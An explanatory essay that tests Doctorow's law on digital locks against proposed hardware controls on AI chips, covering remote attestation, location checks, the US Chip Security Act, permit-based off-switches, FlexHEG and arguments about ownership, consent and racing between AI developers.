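# Doctorow's law and objections to locks on AI chips

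## What does Doctorow's law say, and where does it come from?

Doctorow's law, a maxim about digital locks, holds that when someone puts a lock on something you own and won't give you the key, the lock is not there for your benefit. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights campaigner, coined it in 2009 in an argument about e-books.

AI chips are high-performance processors sold mainly to data centres for training and running AI models. The maxim is relevant to them because policy researchers have proposed adding hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) that report on, verify or restrict how people use the chip. Under some designs, the company that bought the chip could not switch these features off. Critics have compared hardware-enabled mechanisms to the locks on e-books and films, though no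 prominent text seems to quote the maxim by name against them.

### A warning to publishers

Doctorow first made the point in a February 2009 talk at Tools of Change for Publishing, a New York conference held by the technology publisher O'Reilly. He posted the talk online that April as *Digital Distribution and the Whip Hand* (Doctorow, 2009), and wrote out "Doctorow's Law" because people kept asking him about it. There he wrote that if somebody locks a thing you own "against your wishes" and keeps the key from you, "it's not being done to your benefit."

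In the talk, "you" meant a publisher or an author. According to CreativePro's *Tools of Change Notes* (2009), an attendee's report, Doctorow complained that online retailers such as Amazon would not sell a book without digital rights management (DRM) even if the publisher asked them to. DRM is technology that limits what buyers can do with digital goods or devices after the sale. So the property was the publisher's copyright, and the retailer held the key. The attendee's paraphrase is milder than the maxim, saying that whoever locks up your stuff "might not have your interests in mind".

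Doctorow later dropped the words "against your wishes". He left them out of a 2011 keynote to a computer graphics conference, transcribed in Rhizome's *We Copy Like We Breathe* (2011), in which he presented the maxim as the first of three laws. The other two concern fame and the slogan that information wants to be free. His September 2014 column in the magazine *Locus*, *Audible, Comixology, Amazon, and Doctorow's First Law*, also omits the words. He wrote there that when someone locks up your property and "won't give you the key", the lock certainly "isn't there for your benefit."

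Dropping the consent condition makes the law false in some cases. Suppose a student asks a friend to lock away her phone until her exams are over, and the friend keeps the key. The lock helps the student. The 2009 wording doesn't apply, because she asked for the lock, but the 2014 wording does, and it wrongly implies that the lock isn't there for her benefit. The phrase "won't give you the key" restores a little of the lost condition, since it suggests that the owner has asked for the key and been refused. However, that also describes a student who begs for her phone at midnight. The shorter version is catchier, but the maxim is easier to defend with consent left in.

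A manufacturer can argue that customers who knew a device was locked consented to the lock when they bought it. Doctorow rejects this in *By all means, tread on those people*, a 2025 post on his blog Pluralistic. He argues that people have always controlled the things they buy, and that a company that can't accept this should not be in manufacturing. This is a good argument about what sellers ought to demand, but it doesn't show that the buyer never agreed. A better reply is that agreement means little when every seller attaches the same lock, as would happen with AI chips if a government made the lock compulsory.

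### Amazon, Hachette and the law behind the lock

DRM has a weakness that explains why its makers wanted legal help. The seller supplies a scrambled file and a program that unscrambles it for reading or viewing but won't save an unscrambled copy. The program needs a decryption key, so the key sits on the customer's own machine, which Doctorow compares to keeping a bank vault in the robber's living room. Sooner or later a skilled user finds the key. The seller then has to stop that user from telling everyone else, as Doctorow (2011) pointed out in *The Coming War on General Computation*, and no program can do that.

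Anti-circumvention law forbids breaking a digital lock, even for an otherwise lawful purpose. Such laws are modeled on two United Nations copyright treaties of 1996. The United States passed its version, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, in 1998. The statute, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, bans circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans making or supplying tools designed mainly for circumvention. A critic may lawfully quote a few seconds of a film, but unless an exemption applies, she may not remove the lock on the DVD to get them. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, but they lift only the ban on circumvention itself, so supplying the tools remains illegal.

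Doctorow's main illustration is a 2014 dispute between Amazon and Hachette, one of the world's largest publishers. Morris (2014) reported in *Hachette and Amazon end publishing dispute* that Amazon wanted a bigger share of the profits and e-book prices of $9.99 or less. To press its case, Amazon removed pre-order buttons from Hachette's books, cut discounts and slowed deliveries, according to the Associated Press (2014). Doctorow wrote in his *Locus* column that Amazon had also dropped Hachette's e-books from the Kindle store altogether, which looks overstated. In its own statement, which appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon releases statement on Hachette dispute*, Amazon admitted only to buying less print stock and refusing pre-orders. Doctorow is more careful in *Information Doesn't Want to Be Free* (2014), where he describes many titles that Amazon listed as unavailable or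 on back order.

His argument doesn't depend on the stronger version. Hachette's readers had built up libraries of Kindle books that carried Amazon's DRM. Doctorow argued that under anti-circumvention law, which he calls "middleman protection", only Amazon could authorise converting those books to another format, even though Hachette owned the copyrights. Amazon stood to lose from the conversion. Without the lock, Hachette could have fought back by giving those readers a free conversion tool and a discount at rival shops, and many might have left Amazon for good.

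The text of section 1201 complicates this a little. It defines circumvention as bypassing a lock "without the authority of the copyright owner", and here the copyright owner, or its licensee, was on Hachette's side. The definition therefore seems to let a publisher permit its readers to remove the lock from its books. But that permission is of little use without software to remove the lock, and a program that unlocked Hachette's Kindle books would presumably unlock every other publisher's too, so the ban on tools could apply. Doctorow's practical conclusion mostly holds, but his statement that only Amazon could permit removal is too simple.

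By Doctorow's own account, Hachette wanted DRM and had insisted on Amazon's lock for every e-book it sold there. His best-known example therefore doesn't meet the 2009 condition, because nobody locked Hachette's books against its wishes, and it fits only the later wording. It shows that an owner can ask for a lock as protection from pirates and find out years later that the lock mainly protects the company holding the key. The lock did not leave Hachette helpless, since the dispute ended in November 2014 with an agreement that let it set its own e-book prices, but nobody can say what terms it would have won if its readers had been free to leave Amazon.

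### What the maxim claims

With the consent clause restored, the maxim has three conditions: you own the thing, you did not agree to the lock, and you cannot get the key. If all three hold, the maxim's conclusion is that the lock serves somebody else.

An owner who holds the key can keep a useful lock shut, so withholding the key changes what happens only when the owner wants the lock open and someone else wants it closed. It is reasonable to suspect that a lock-maker who withholds the key does so for those occasions.

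Doctorow's law is a rule for inferring motives, and evidence can show that the inference is wrong. Owners make mistakes, and criminals trick them. A lock serves its owner if it stays shut when a fraudster persuades the owner to open it. Doctorow partly concedes this in the 2020 Pluralistic post *Descartes' God has failed and Thompson's Satan rules our computers*, accepting that some people would choose badly if they could decide which software makers their computers trusted. The law also doesn't account for a company having more than one motive for the same lock. When Google announced that it would have to approve apps before Android users could install them, it said the aim was to keep out malicious software. Doctorow agreed that Google works hard to protect its customers from outside attackers, but objected that it also profits from blocking programs that cut into its revenue.

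The conclusion that a lock does not serve you doesn't settle whether the lock is bad, because it may serve someone else with a fair claim, such as a neighbour or the public. In *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, a talk at Google, Doctorow (2012) gives the example of smart meters that turn down household heating at peak times. These meters let a power company switch off coal plants, and they work best if the household can't overrule them. He worries about who might hijack such a meter, but he doesn't call it an unmixed evil.

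### From books to computers

By 2011, Doctorow had stopped treating locks as mainly a copyright problem. His talk that year presents the copyright fight as the start of a much longer conflict over general-purpose computers, which can run any program anyone can write. He argues that lawmakers get computers wrong because they think a computer is like a car, with programs as removable features. A legislature can ban hands-free phones in cars, and a car without one is still a car. Doctorow thinks a computer is instead like a wheel. No legislature would order a wheel that works for everybody except bank robbers, because everyone can see that no such wheel is possible.

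A computer is "Turing complete" if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Harris, in *People, not information, want to be free*, reports Doctorow telling a London audience that nobody can build a computer that is "Turing complete minus one", meaning one that can run every program except a forbidden one. Engineers can instead build a computer that is able to run the forbidden program but blocks it. Doctorow's standard example is a DVD player whose software blocks a disc from another region, even though the player has everything it needs to show the film. A rule that a chip may train any AI model except a dangerous one would have to work the same way, by blocking training that the chip is able to do.

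The distinction matters because an owner who can find the refusing program can delete it, so the designer has to hide it from the owner and make it hard to stop. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG shipped six million audio CDs that silently altered the customer's operating system to prevent copying. The alteration concealed any file whose name began with a certain string of characters. Virus writers then put the same characters in their own file names, and antivirus programs could no longer detect the viruses. This was unusually careless work, and a better-built lock need not fail this way, but it shows why Doctorow considers a layer that the owner can't inspect dangerous whatever its purpose.

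Anti-circumvention law spread from media to devices in a similar way. Software is a copyrighted work, and almost every device now contains some. In *Sole and Despotic Dominion*, Doctorow argues that a manufacturer can therefore add a thin layer of DRM to a tractor or a printer and legally oblige customers to follow its commercial preferences. Courts have not always allowed this. The printer maker Lexmark lost when it used section 1201 to sue a company that helped customers refill cartridges. Doctorow thought later cartridges, which contain far more code, might give a manufacturer a stronger case.

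Doctorow developed this into a principle broader than the maxim. In an essay for the blog of the publisher Tor, he proposed two laws for technology. The first is "Computers should obey their owners", and the second is that telling the truth about computers and their security should always be legal. He conceded that both could cause mischief, and said he could write a hundred stories about how they might go wrong, but argued that machines built to control their owners would do more harm. In his 2012 talk, he acknowledged two further difficulties. Aircraft and nuclear reactors may be special cases, since regulators already supervise them so closely that official control over their software might not spread to other machines. The owner of a computer is also often not the person using it, as when an employer owns a laptop or a hire firm owns a car, and Doctorow said he had no solution to conflicts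 between owners and users. Owner and user also differ when a data centre rents its chips to other companies.

He still makes similar arguments. In *Jailbreaking isn't theft*, a June 2026 post on Pluralistic, he warned that the US president could order American firms to disable phones and tractors in Canada, and he blamed Canada's anti-circumvention law for stopping local companies from selling a fix. He did not extend the point to AI, writing that cutting Canada off from American chatbots would change nothing.

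### Palladium and remote attestation

The part of Doctorow's writing closest to the chip debate concerns Palladium, a design that Microsoft engineers showed to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in 2002. They proposed adding a second, sealed processor to every personal computer, one that would break if anyone tried to open or remove it. Doctorow, in *The battle for Ring Zero*, a 2022 essay, describes two jobs for it. It could tell the computer's own operating system whether anyone had tampered with the software. It could also perform remote attestation, a cryptographic report by which a device proves to a distant party what software it is running. The procedure has four steps:

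1. As the computer starts, the sealed processor records a digital fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the software changes.
2. The distant party sends the processor a random number, which cryptographers call a nonce.
3. The processor combines the nonce with its list of fingerprints and signs the result with a private key that never leaves the chip.
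4. The distant party checks the signature using the matching public key. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out a replay of some older report, and compares the fingerprints with those of software it trusts.

Doctorow finds remote attestation useful. Someone about to send a confidential message could first use it to check that the recipient's computer isn't running a program that will leak the message. Previously, nobody could learn that about a distant machine without inspecting it.

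He also says the idea keeps him awake at night. A manufacturer could use the sealed processor to shut out competing operating systems, or a government could order the manufacturer to block privacy tools. A criminal who found a flaw in the processor could run programs that the owner couldn't see or stop, and nobody could repair the flaw because the design doesn't allow updates. Employers, schools and abusive partners could demand proof that a machine is running their monitoring software. Doctorow writes at one point that all the risks have come to pass, but later that nobody has built the full Palladium and that insiders have only rarely abused the partial versions. The second statement is more specific, and it makes the essay mostly a warning about what the design permits.

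His objection is about who controls the processor. The 2012 talk contrasts two ways of setting up a security chip. In "lockdown" mode, the chip comes with a fixed list of software makers it trusts, and the computer won't start software from anyone else. In "certainty" mode, the owner writes the list, and the chip reports whether the software matches it. Doctorow wants the second kind in his own computer. When Microsoft first presented Palladium, Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had suggested a similar "owner override", a physical switch that would let the owner change which keys the chip trusts. Doctorow judges whom a chip is for by whether its designer is willing to include such a switch.

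Such an override protects the owner from viruses and the manufacturer, but it doesn't help a film studio that wants protection from the owner. Remote attestation convinces an outsider who distrusts the owner only because the owner can't reach the signing key and use it to sign a false report. A regulator who wanted proof of what a data centre was running on its AI chips would need the data centre to have no access to that key.

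## Which proposed controls on AI chips would lock the owner out?

Most proposed controls on AI chips keep some key from the data centre that buys the chips, but the effect on the owner depends on the key. An owner without the signing key used in remote attestation can still run any program and just can't send a false report. With licensing, an outsider holds the key and uses it to issue permits, and the chip stops running when the permits stop. Licensing is much closer to the locks Doctorow had in mind, although attestation can become part of such a lock.

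### Checking where a chip is

Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions by shipping chips through other countries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that location checks would give honest owners a cheap way to prove they still have their chips.

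In a typical check, a server sends the chip a nonce, as in remote attestation, and times the signed reply. A signal covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km and the chip must be within 500 km of the server. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign.

An owner can delay a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. If the reply takes 15 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 1,500 km from the server. To make a distant chip look near, the owner would have to extract its private key and put the key in a computer beside the server, or find a faster route than fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would treat a 5-millisecond reply as proof that the chip is within 750 km, not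 500 km.

In this check, a reply within 5 milliseconds would place a chip within 500 km of Singapore, an area that includes much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Indonesia but no part of China. That would show that a chip sold to a Singapore data centre had not gone to China, but not that it was still in Singapore. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At fibre speed, a signal travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond.

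Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already runs a service of this kind. Its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software uses signal delays and server operating data to check whether the chips are where they should be. Nvidia first offered it as an optional installation. A data centre that installs it on those terms stays in control, because it can remove the software and keep using its chips.

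On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the previously optional software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier described a milder condition, under which cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. A neocloud that refuses the new terms presumably risks its supply of chips, so its consent doesn't mean much. But the tool reports on the chips and does not stop them from working.

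### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that it would cost the government about $12 million through 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Michigan congressman Huizenga proposed adding a version to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). By July, the Senate's managers planned to include the Act in their own defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

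On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the Act and related chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the measures needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put them in the defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to become law. But on 4 December negotiators had yet to release the final text, which may differ from the June version.

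Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could choose among these options, and could vary them by region and by company:

- periodic inspections or stock counts at the data centre
- periodic statements by a US company, or another organisation that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
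- location checks by timed signals, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

An owner subject to any of these controls could still run whatever it liked. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user and require a report whenever a check failed, but a failed check would not switch the chip off.

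Under the committee's March version of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the final rule "includes" a duty to report failed checks. The June text weakens this to "may include". The March version also called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June version ties verification to what Commerce recommends after its own study.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did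 not respond to a request for confirmation. Foster's account is easier to believe now that Nvidia plans to impose its own tracking software on foreign customers.

Under the June text, nothing in the Act may be read "to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that could hinder the chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip from outside, and geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The same rule covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

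The kill-switch clause does not forbid officials to require an off-switch; it only denies that Congress is ordering them to. Under another part of the text, Commerce would have to study possible "enhancements" to the chips within two years of the Act's passage, and every year for three years after that. The study would cover ways to stop tampering and any other method that Commerce thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use". Commerce could then require the enhancements it considered appropriate. Since an off-switch prevents unauthorized use, an official could require one as an enhancement and argue that nobody had directed the choice.

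However, the same list covers chips located in the United States, and Congress presumably means that item as a real limit, so a court might treat kill switches the same way. FDD Action (2026), a group lobbying for the bill, also describes the study modestly, as identifying "what enhancements, if any" officials should use. Rehman worries instead that the stronger measures will come too late or not at all. The 2025 bill obliged Commerce to require any enhancements it found appropriate. The newer text only allows it to, and the deadlines could delay them for about four years. If Congress wants to rule out kill switches, it would be safest to write that the secretary "may not require" them.

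### Permits that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid, cryptographically signed permit, which the owner can deliver without a network connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The permit is a small file, signed by a regulator, that identifies the chip, limits how many clock cycles it may run, and includes a serial number to prevent reuse. Petrie's sample permit allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

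Petrie estimates that engineers could build a robust version of the firmware in about six months and release it within a year. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that its H100 chip, launched in 2022, already has the necessary security features. Nvidia set a partial precedent in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler than that, because the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

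The plan also covers chips that customers already own. Petrie suggests that a government could compel owners to install the update, or make it a condition of easy approval for future purchases. The update would permanently block older firmware, so owners could not reverse it. Buyers of new chips can refuse a lock they know about, but these owners would get the lock after they had bought the chips.

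Firmware protects the chip at only a few points, and a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into the circuits of future chips instead. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works only while it has permission.

When a data centre switches on one of these chips, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the chip can't do useful work yet. Each block generates its own nonce, and the data centre sends the nonces to the authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries. If the authoriser approves, it signs a permit for each nonce with its private key and sends the permits back. Each block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits. It also checks that the permit matches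 its own nonce, which stops the owner from reusing an old permit or one issued for another chip. If both checks pass, the block adds the permitted amount to its allowance and starts working.

Each operation uses one unit of the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working, and the chip can't compute properly until a new permit arrives. Petrie designed the chip to stop without an "off" command because no signal can reliably reach a smuggled chip that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. A law-abiding owner therefore also depends on a steady supply of permits. Petrie suggests making each permit last for days, so that if the network failed, somebody could carry new ones to the data centre on a storage device.

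Removing the lock would be very hard. Petrie calculates that 10,000 security blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. The design also avoids the main weakness of DRM, because an embedded off-switch contains only the public key, which can only check signatures, not produce them. An owner who took the chip apart would find no secret to copy, so the keyholder would need anti-circumvention law much less than film studios do.

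While a permit lasts, the owner can run any program, and the authoriser learns nothing about the work. Petrie therefore thinks most owners would prefer licensing to remote monitoring. That may be true of companies that mainly want secrecy, but in exchange for privacy they give up control of the chip. Location checks reveal something about the chip to an outsider but leave the owner free to use it. However, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that officials could use location reports to find chips in banned countries and deactivate them, which would make location checks part of a lock.

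An owner might try to gain some independence by saving up permits. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators could demand proof that a chip had used its old permits before issuing more. Petrie leaves open who should decide on permits but thinks it should probably not be the manufacturer, which has its own business interests. That seems wise, because O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies could use hardware-enabled mechanisms to enforce their terms of service, for instance by stopping customers from using cheaper gaming chips for large-scale AI training.

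Both of Petrie's designs remain proposals, and the embedded version would have to wait for a new generation of chips.

### FlexHEG

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, could enforce much more detailed rules. It would place a secure processor next to the AI chip, where it could inspect the instructions and data going in and out and block anything that broke a rule. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both. If someone forced it open, the device could erase its secret keys or disable itself. The rules would be software, so whoever had the authority to update them could do so without replacing the hardware.

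One possible rule would limit how many chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues note that training the most advanced AI models takes very large groups of linked chips, often more than 100,000. A secure processor could refuse connections above some number, which would stop the largest training runs without affecting small users. Petrie's off-switch can't distinguish between the two. The chip would be able to do the forbidden work, but a separate layer would stop it, as with Doctorow's DVD player.

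Anyone from a chip's owner to a group of states could set FlexHEG's rules. A cloud company might program its own chips to load its secret AI models only inside its own buildings, and keep the power to change that rule. That would be close to the "certainty" mode that Doctorow wants for his own computer. An AI company might instead want to prove to a rival that it was keeping a promise to limit its training. It would then have to give up the power to change the rule alone, like a student who hands over her phone until her exams are over. If a group of states set the rules by treaty, a data centre might have no say. The hardware could be identical in all these cases, so whether FlexHEG locks out the owner depends on who controls updates to the rules.

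FlexHEG is also the furthest of these technologies from use, since it needs both new hardware and an enclosure that can resist tampering by a determined government. O'Gara and colleagues list tamper resistance as an open problem for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general, along with privacy, cost and deployment time.

### Plan A and the keyholders

Under the chip rules in Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, either the United States or China could halt work. The company that owns the chips would hold neither veto and could keep working only if both governments allowed it.

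Permits are one way to give governments the power to stop a chip. If a chip accepted only permits signed by two governments, either could stop it by declining to sign. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them such as two-thirds, mainly to limit the damage if someone steals a key. If two-thirds of thirty governments had to sign, no single government would have a veto.

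A data centre that buys its chips owns them under every design, so the law's first condition always holds. The table shows whether each design meets the other two, that the owner did not agree to the lock and cannot get the key. It also shows whether the feature can stop the chip, since a tool that only reports is hardly a lock. Licensing meets every condition when a government imposes it. If a company instead chose the same circuits as an off-switch to deter thieves and signed its own permits, the lock would meet neither of the law's other two conditions.

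| Design | Keyholder | Can it stop the chip? | Imposed on the owner? | Key withheld from the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's location software, installed by choice | Owner | No | No | No |
| The same software, required of non-US neoclouds | Nvidia | No | Yes, as a condition of business | Owner can't freely opt out |
| Timed location checks under the Chip Security Act | US Commerce Department | No | Yes | Only the key that signs reports |
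| FlexHEG with the owner's rules | Owner | Yes | No | No |
| FlexHEG with rules set by states | Those states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory offline licensing | Regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory embedded off-switch | Regulator or group of states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan A | United States and China | Yes, by either government | Yes | Yes |

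## If a lock does not serve the owner, is that a reason to oppose it?

Critics who compare chip controls to DRM mostly object to the likely consequences, and only some argue from the owner's rights. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (Vipra, 2024) calls the controls "a kind of technological protection measure", a term that also covers paywalls and copy limits. Vipra notes that nobody openly proposes chip controls mainly to protect intellectual property, but thinks they may end up doing that anyway. DRM made it hard for customers to leave a provider and helped a few companies dominate entertainment. Vipra argues that temporary licences for chips would similarly let chip designers or the US government restrict how companies and universities train AI models, in a market that already has few competitors.

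Rohlf (2024), a computer security specialist, finds hardware-enabled mechanisms "conceptually very similar" to DRM in their design, enforcement and implementation. In the design Rohlf describes, a licensed chip would also report its usage to whoever granted the licence. But Rohlf mainly doubts that such locks would hold against a determined government, and does not argue that they would wrong the owner. The Center for a New American Security (2024), a Washington think tank that supports hardware-enabled mechanisms, cites the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps as an example already in use. That block is the same sort of lock as the Google restriction Doctorow objected to.

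No prominent critic seems to cite Doctorow by name against chip controls. The nearest match is *The ITC Wars*, a thread on the forum of Purism, which sells privacy-focused computers. Below a link to Doctorow's talk on general-purpose computers, one user worries that governments may eventually ban software unless an AI that "follows the rules" has written it. Another doesn't see how AI is relevant, since ordinary proprietary software already denies people control of their devices. Neither mentions Doctorow's law or any proposal for AI chips.

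The argument from ownership also appears without Doctorow's name. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected to "DRM on my hardware that controls what I can and cannot do" in response to a suggestion that manufacturers might one day have to redesign home computers so that they couldn't train AI. Another reader answered that anyone who believes advanced AI endangers humanity should think about the effect on everybody, not about what a few hobbyists hate.

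### The missing premise

These two readers could agree that the lock wouldn't benefit the hobbyist, but they disagree about whether that matters. A critic who objects that the lock is "not for your benefit" must also claim that a lock on someone's property ought to serve the owner. That claim needs its own defence. Doctorow believes something close to it, that computers should obey their owners.

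The claim is too strong as a rule without exceptions, because most people accept some limits on what owners may do with dangerous property. It is easier to defend a weaker claim, that anyone who imposes a lock that works against the owner should have to provide a good justification for it.

Supporters of chip controls usually justify the lock as protection for people whom a dangerous AI system might harm. Doctorow's law is most useful against a seller who says that a lock protects the customer when it mainly protects the seller, and chip controls involve less of this pretence. Keep the Future Human, an essay that favours them, says openly that owning the hardware would not entitle users to run whatever they liked on it. A critic therefore gets further by disputing the danger, as Rohlf does in doubting that larger models are less safe, or by arguing that a milder rule would work.

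### The comparison with controlled medicines

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that milder rules of this kind are already normal. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), he defends the chip rules in Plan A by comparing them with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register with the government and submit to inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Plan A would put similar duties on chip factories, their customers and data centres.

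A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Alexander guesses that the chip rules would raise prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. He admits that the medicine rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. But he argues that they haven't produced a surveillance state, and that chip factories would be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them.

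The comparison is convincing for registration and inspection, but Alexander's list of rules also lets the US and China halt chips. Medicine rules bind the people who make and sell the drug, but no official can stop a tablet from working after the patient has taken it home. The rules also partly protect the patient from addiction, so they aren't a clear example of a restriction that serves only other people.

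An inspector who suspects a pharmacy usually has to build a case, and then officials have to enforce the decision. A regulator who withholds a chip permit stops the data centre at once, and the owner has to argue its case while the chips are off. Some supporters consider this an advantage. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for FlexHEG, argues that penalties after the event may not be enough, because an AI catastrophe could make them pointless. That is a good reason to prevent the worst uses in advance, but it wouldn't justify a lock against harms that a court could put right.

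Speed limiters on lorries are a closer precedent. The European Union requires heavy lorries to carry a device that limits them to about 90 km/h. The device works inside the haulier's property, mainly for the safety of other people, and few would call it tyranny. So acting inside the buyer's property can't be enough to condemn a lock.

However, a speed limiter applies the same rule to every lorry, and nobody can use it to stop one particular haulier. For chips, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, distinguish fixed rules, which would generally be the same for everyone, from "discretionary" controls such as operating licences, which an authority could refuse to a particular company. A cap on how many chips can work together is much like a speed limiter, but a renewable permit gives the authority far more power over the owner and needs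 a stronger justification.

### When an owner gains by giving up the key

Sometimes a lock helps owners only because they can't open it. Suppose two rival developers can each either race to build a dangerously powerful AI system or hold back. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

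If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

Suppose that both developers put locks on their chips that block the dangerous training run, and that neither can remove its own lock. Neither can race, so both get 3. If each developer kept the key to its own lock, the original reasoning would apply again. Each would do better by opening its lock whatever the other did, so both would open them and end up with 1. A lock that its owner can open doesn't change the outcome here, so the lock is valuable only because the owner doesn't have the key.

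Like the student who gave up her phone, both developers agreed to their locks, so only the shorter wording of Doctorow's law gets the case wrong. The maxim is still partly true, because once B is locked, A's own lock reduces A's payoff from the 4 it could get by racing to 3. A's lock benefits B, and A accepts it in exchange for B being locked too. If only A had a lock, A would get 0, which is worse than if nobody had one.

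Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call such an arrangement a "binding commitment". An owner would set a rule for its chips that it could not revoke for a chosen period, and the chips would prove to others that the rule was in force. Since neither side wants to be the only one locked, they suggest that rivals could take turns committing a portion of their chips. A developer whose rival then backed out would have given up little. Each rival could also promise to renew well before its commitment expired, so a failure to renew would serve as a warning.

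Locks aren't always necessary for this. If racing alone were worth only 2, each developer would hold back if it were sure the other would too. O'Gara and colleagues describe this kind of problem, in which organisations race because they suspect their competitors of breaking the rules. Trustworthy reports could solve it without stopping any chips. Reports might also work when racing alone would be worth 4, if they exposed cheating early enough for the other side to catch up.

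Petrie, Aarne and colleagues use a simple model to estimate when an agreement between major powers would hold if it relied only on verification. It would probably be stable if a cheater had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. At these limits, cheating is worth about as much as keeping the agreement. If the agreement is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are each worth 0, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1. Locks matter most when a cheater could win before anyone noticed, or when a government thinks winning would be worth much more than the model's limit.

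### Can the buyer refuse?

The two developers chose their locks, and each got something in return. A data centre that imports AI chips may have no choice and get nothing in return. Vipra points out that all the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology at some stage of production. The United States could therefore require a lock as a condition of export, even for chips made abroad, and a buyer that disliked Nvidia's terms would find the same lock on a competitor's chips. The buyer could wait for unrestricted chips from China or its own country, but either choice could leave it years behind.

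One reply is that importers would still gain. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments might restrict exports less if they could monitor the chips, so buyers in countries where smuggling is common might get chips they otherwise couldn't. That may well be true, but the government offering the locked chip would also forbid the sale of an unlocked one, so a buyer's acceptance shows only that it prefers the lock to a ban.

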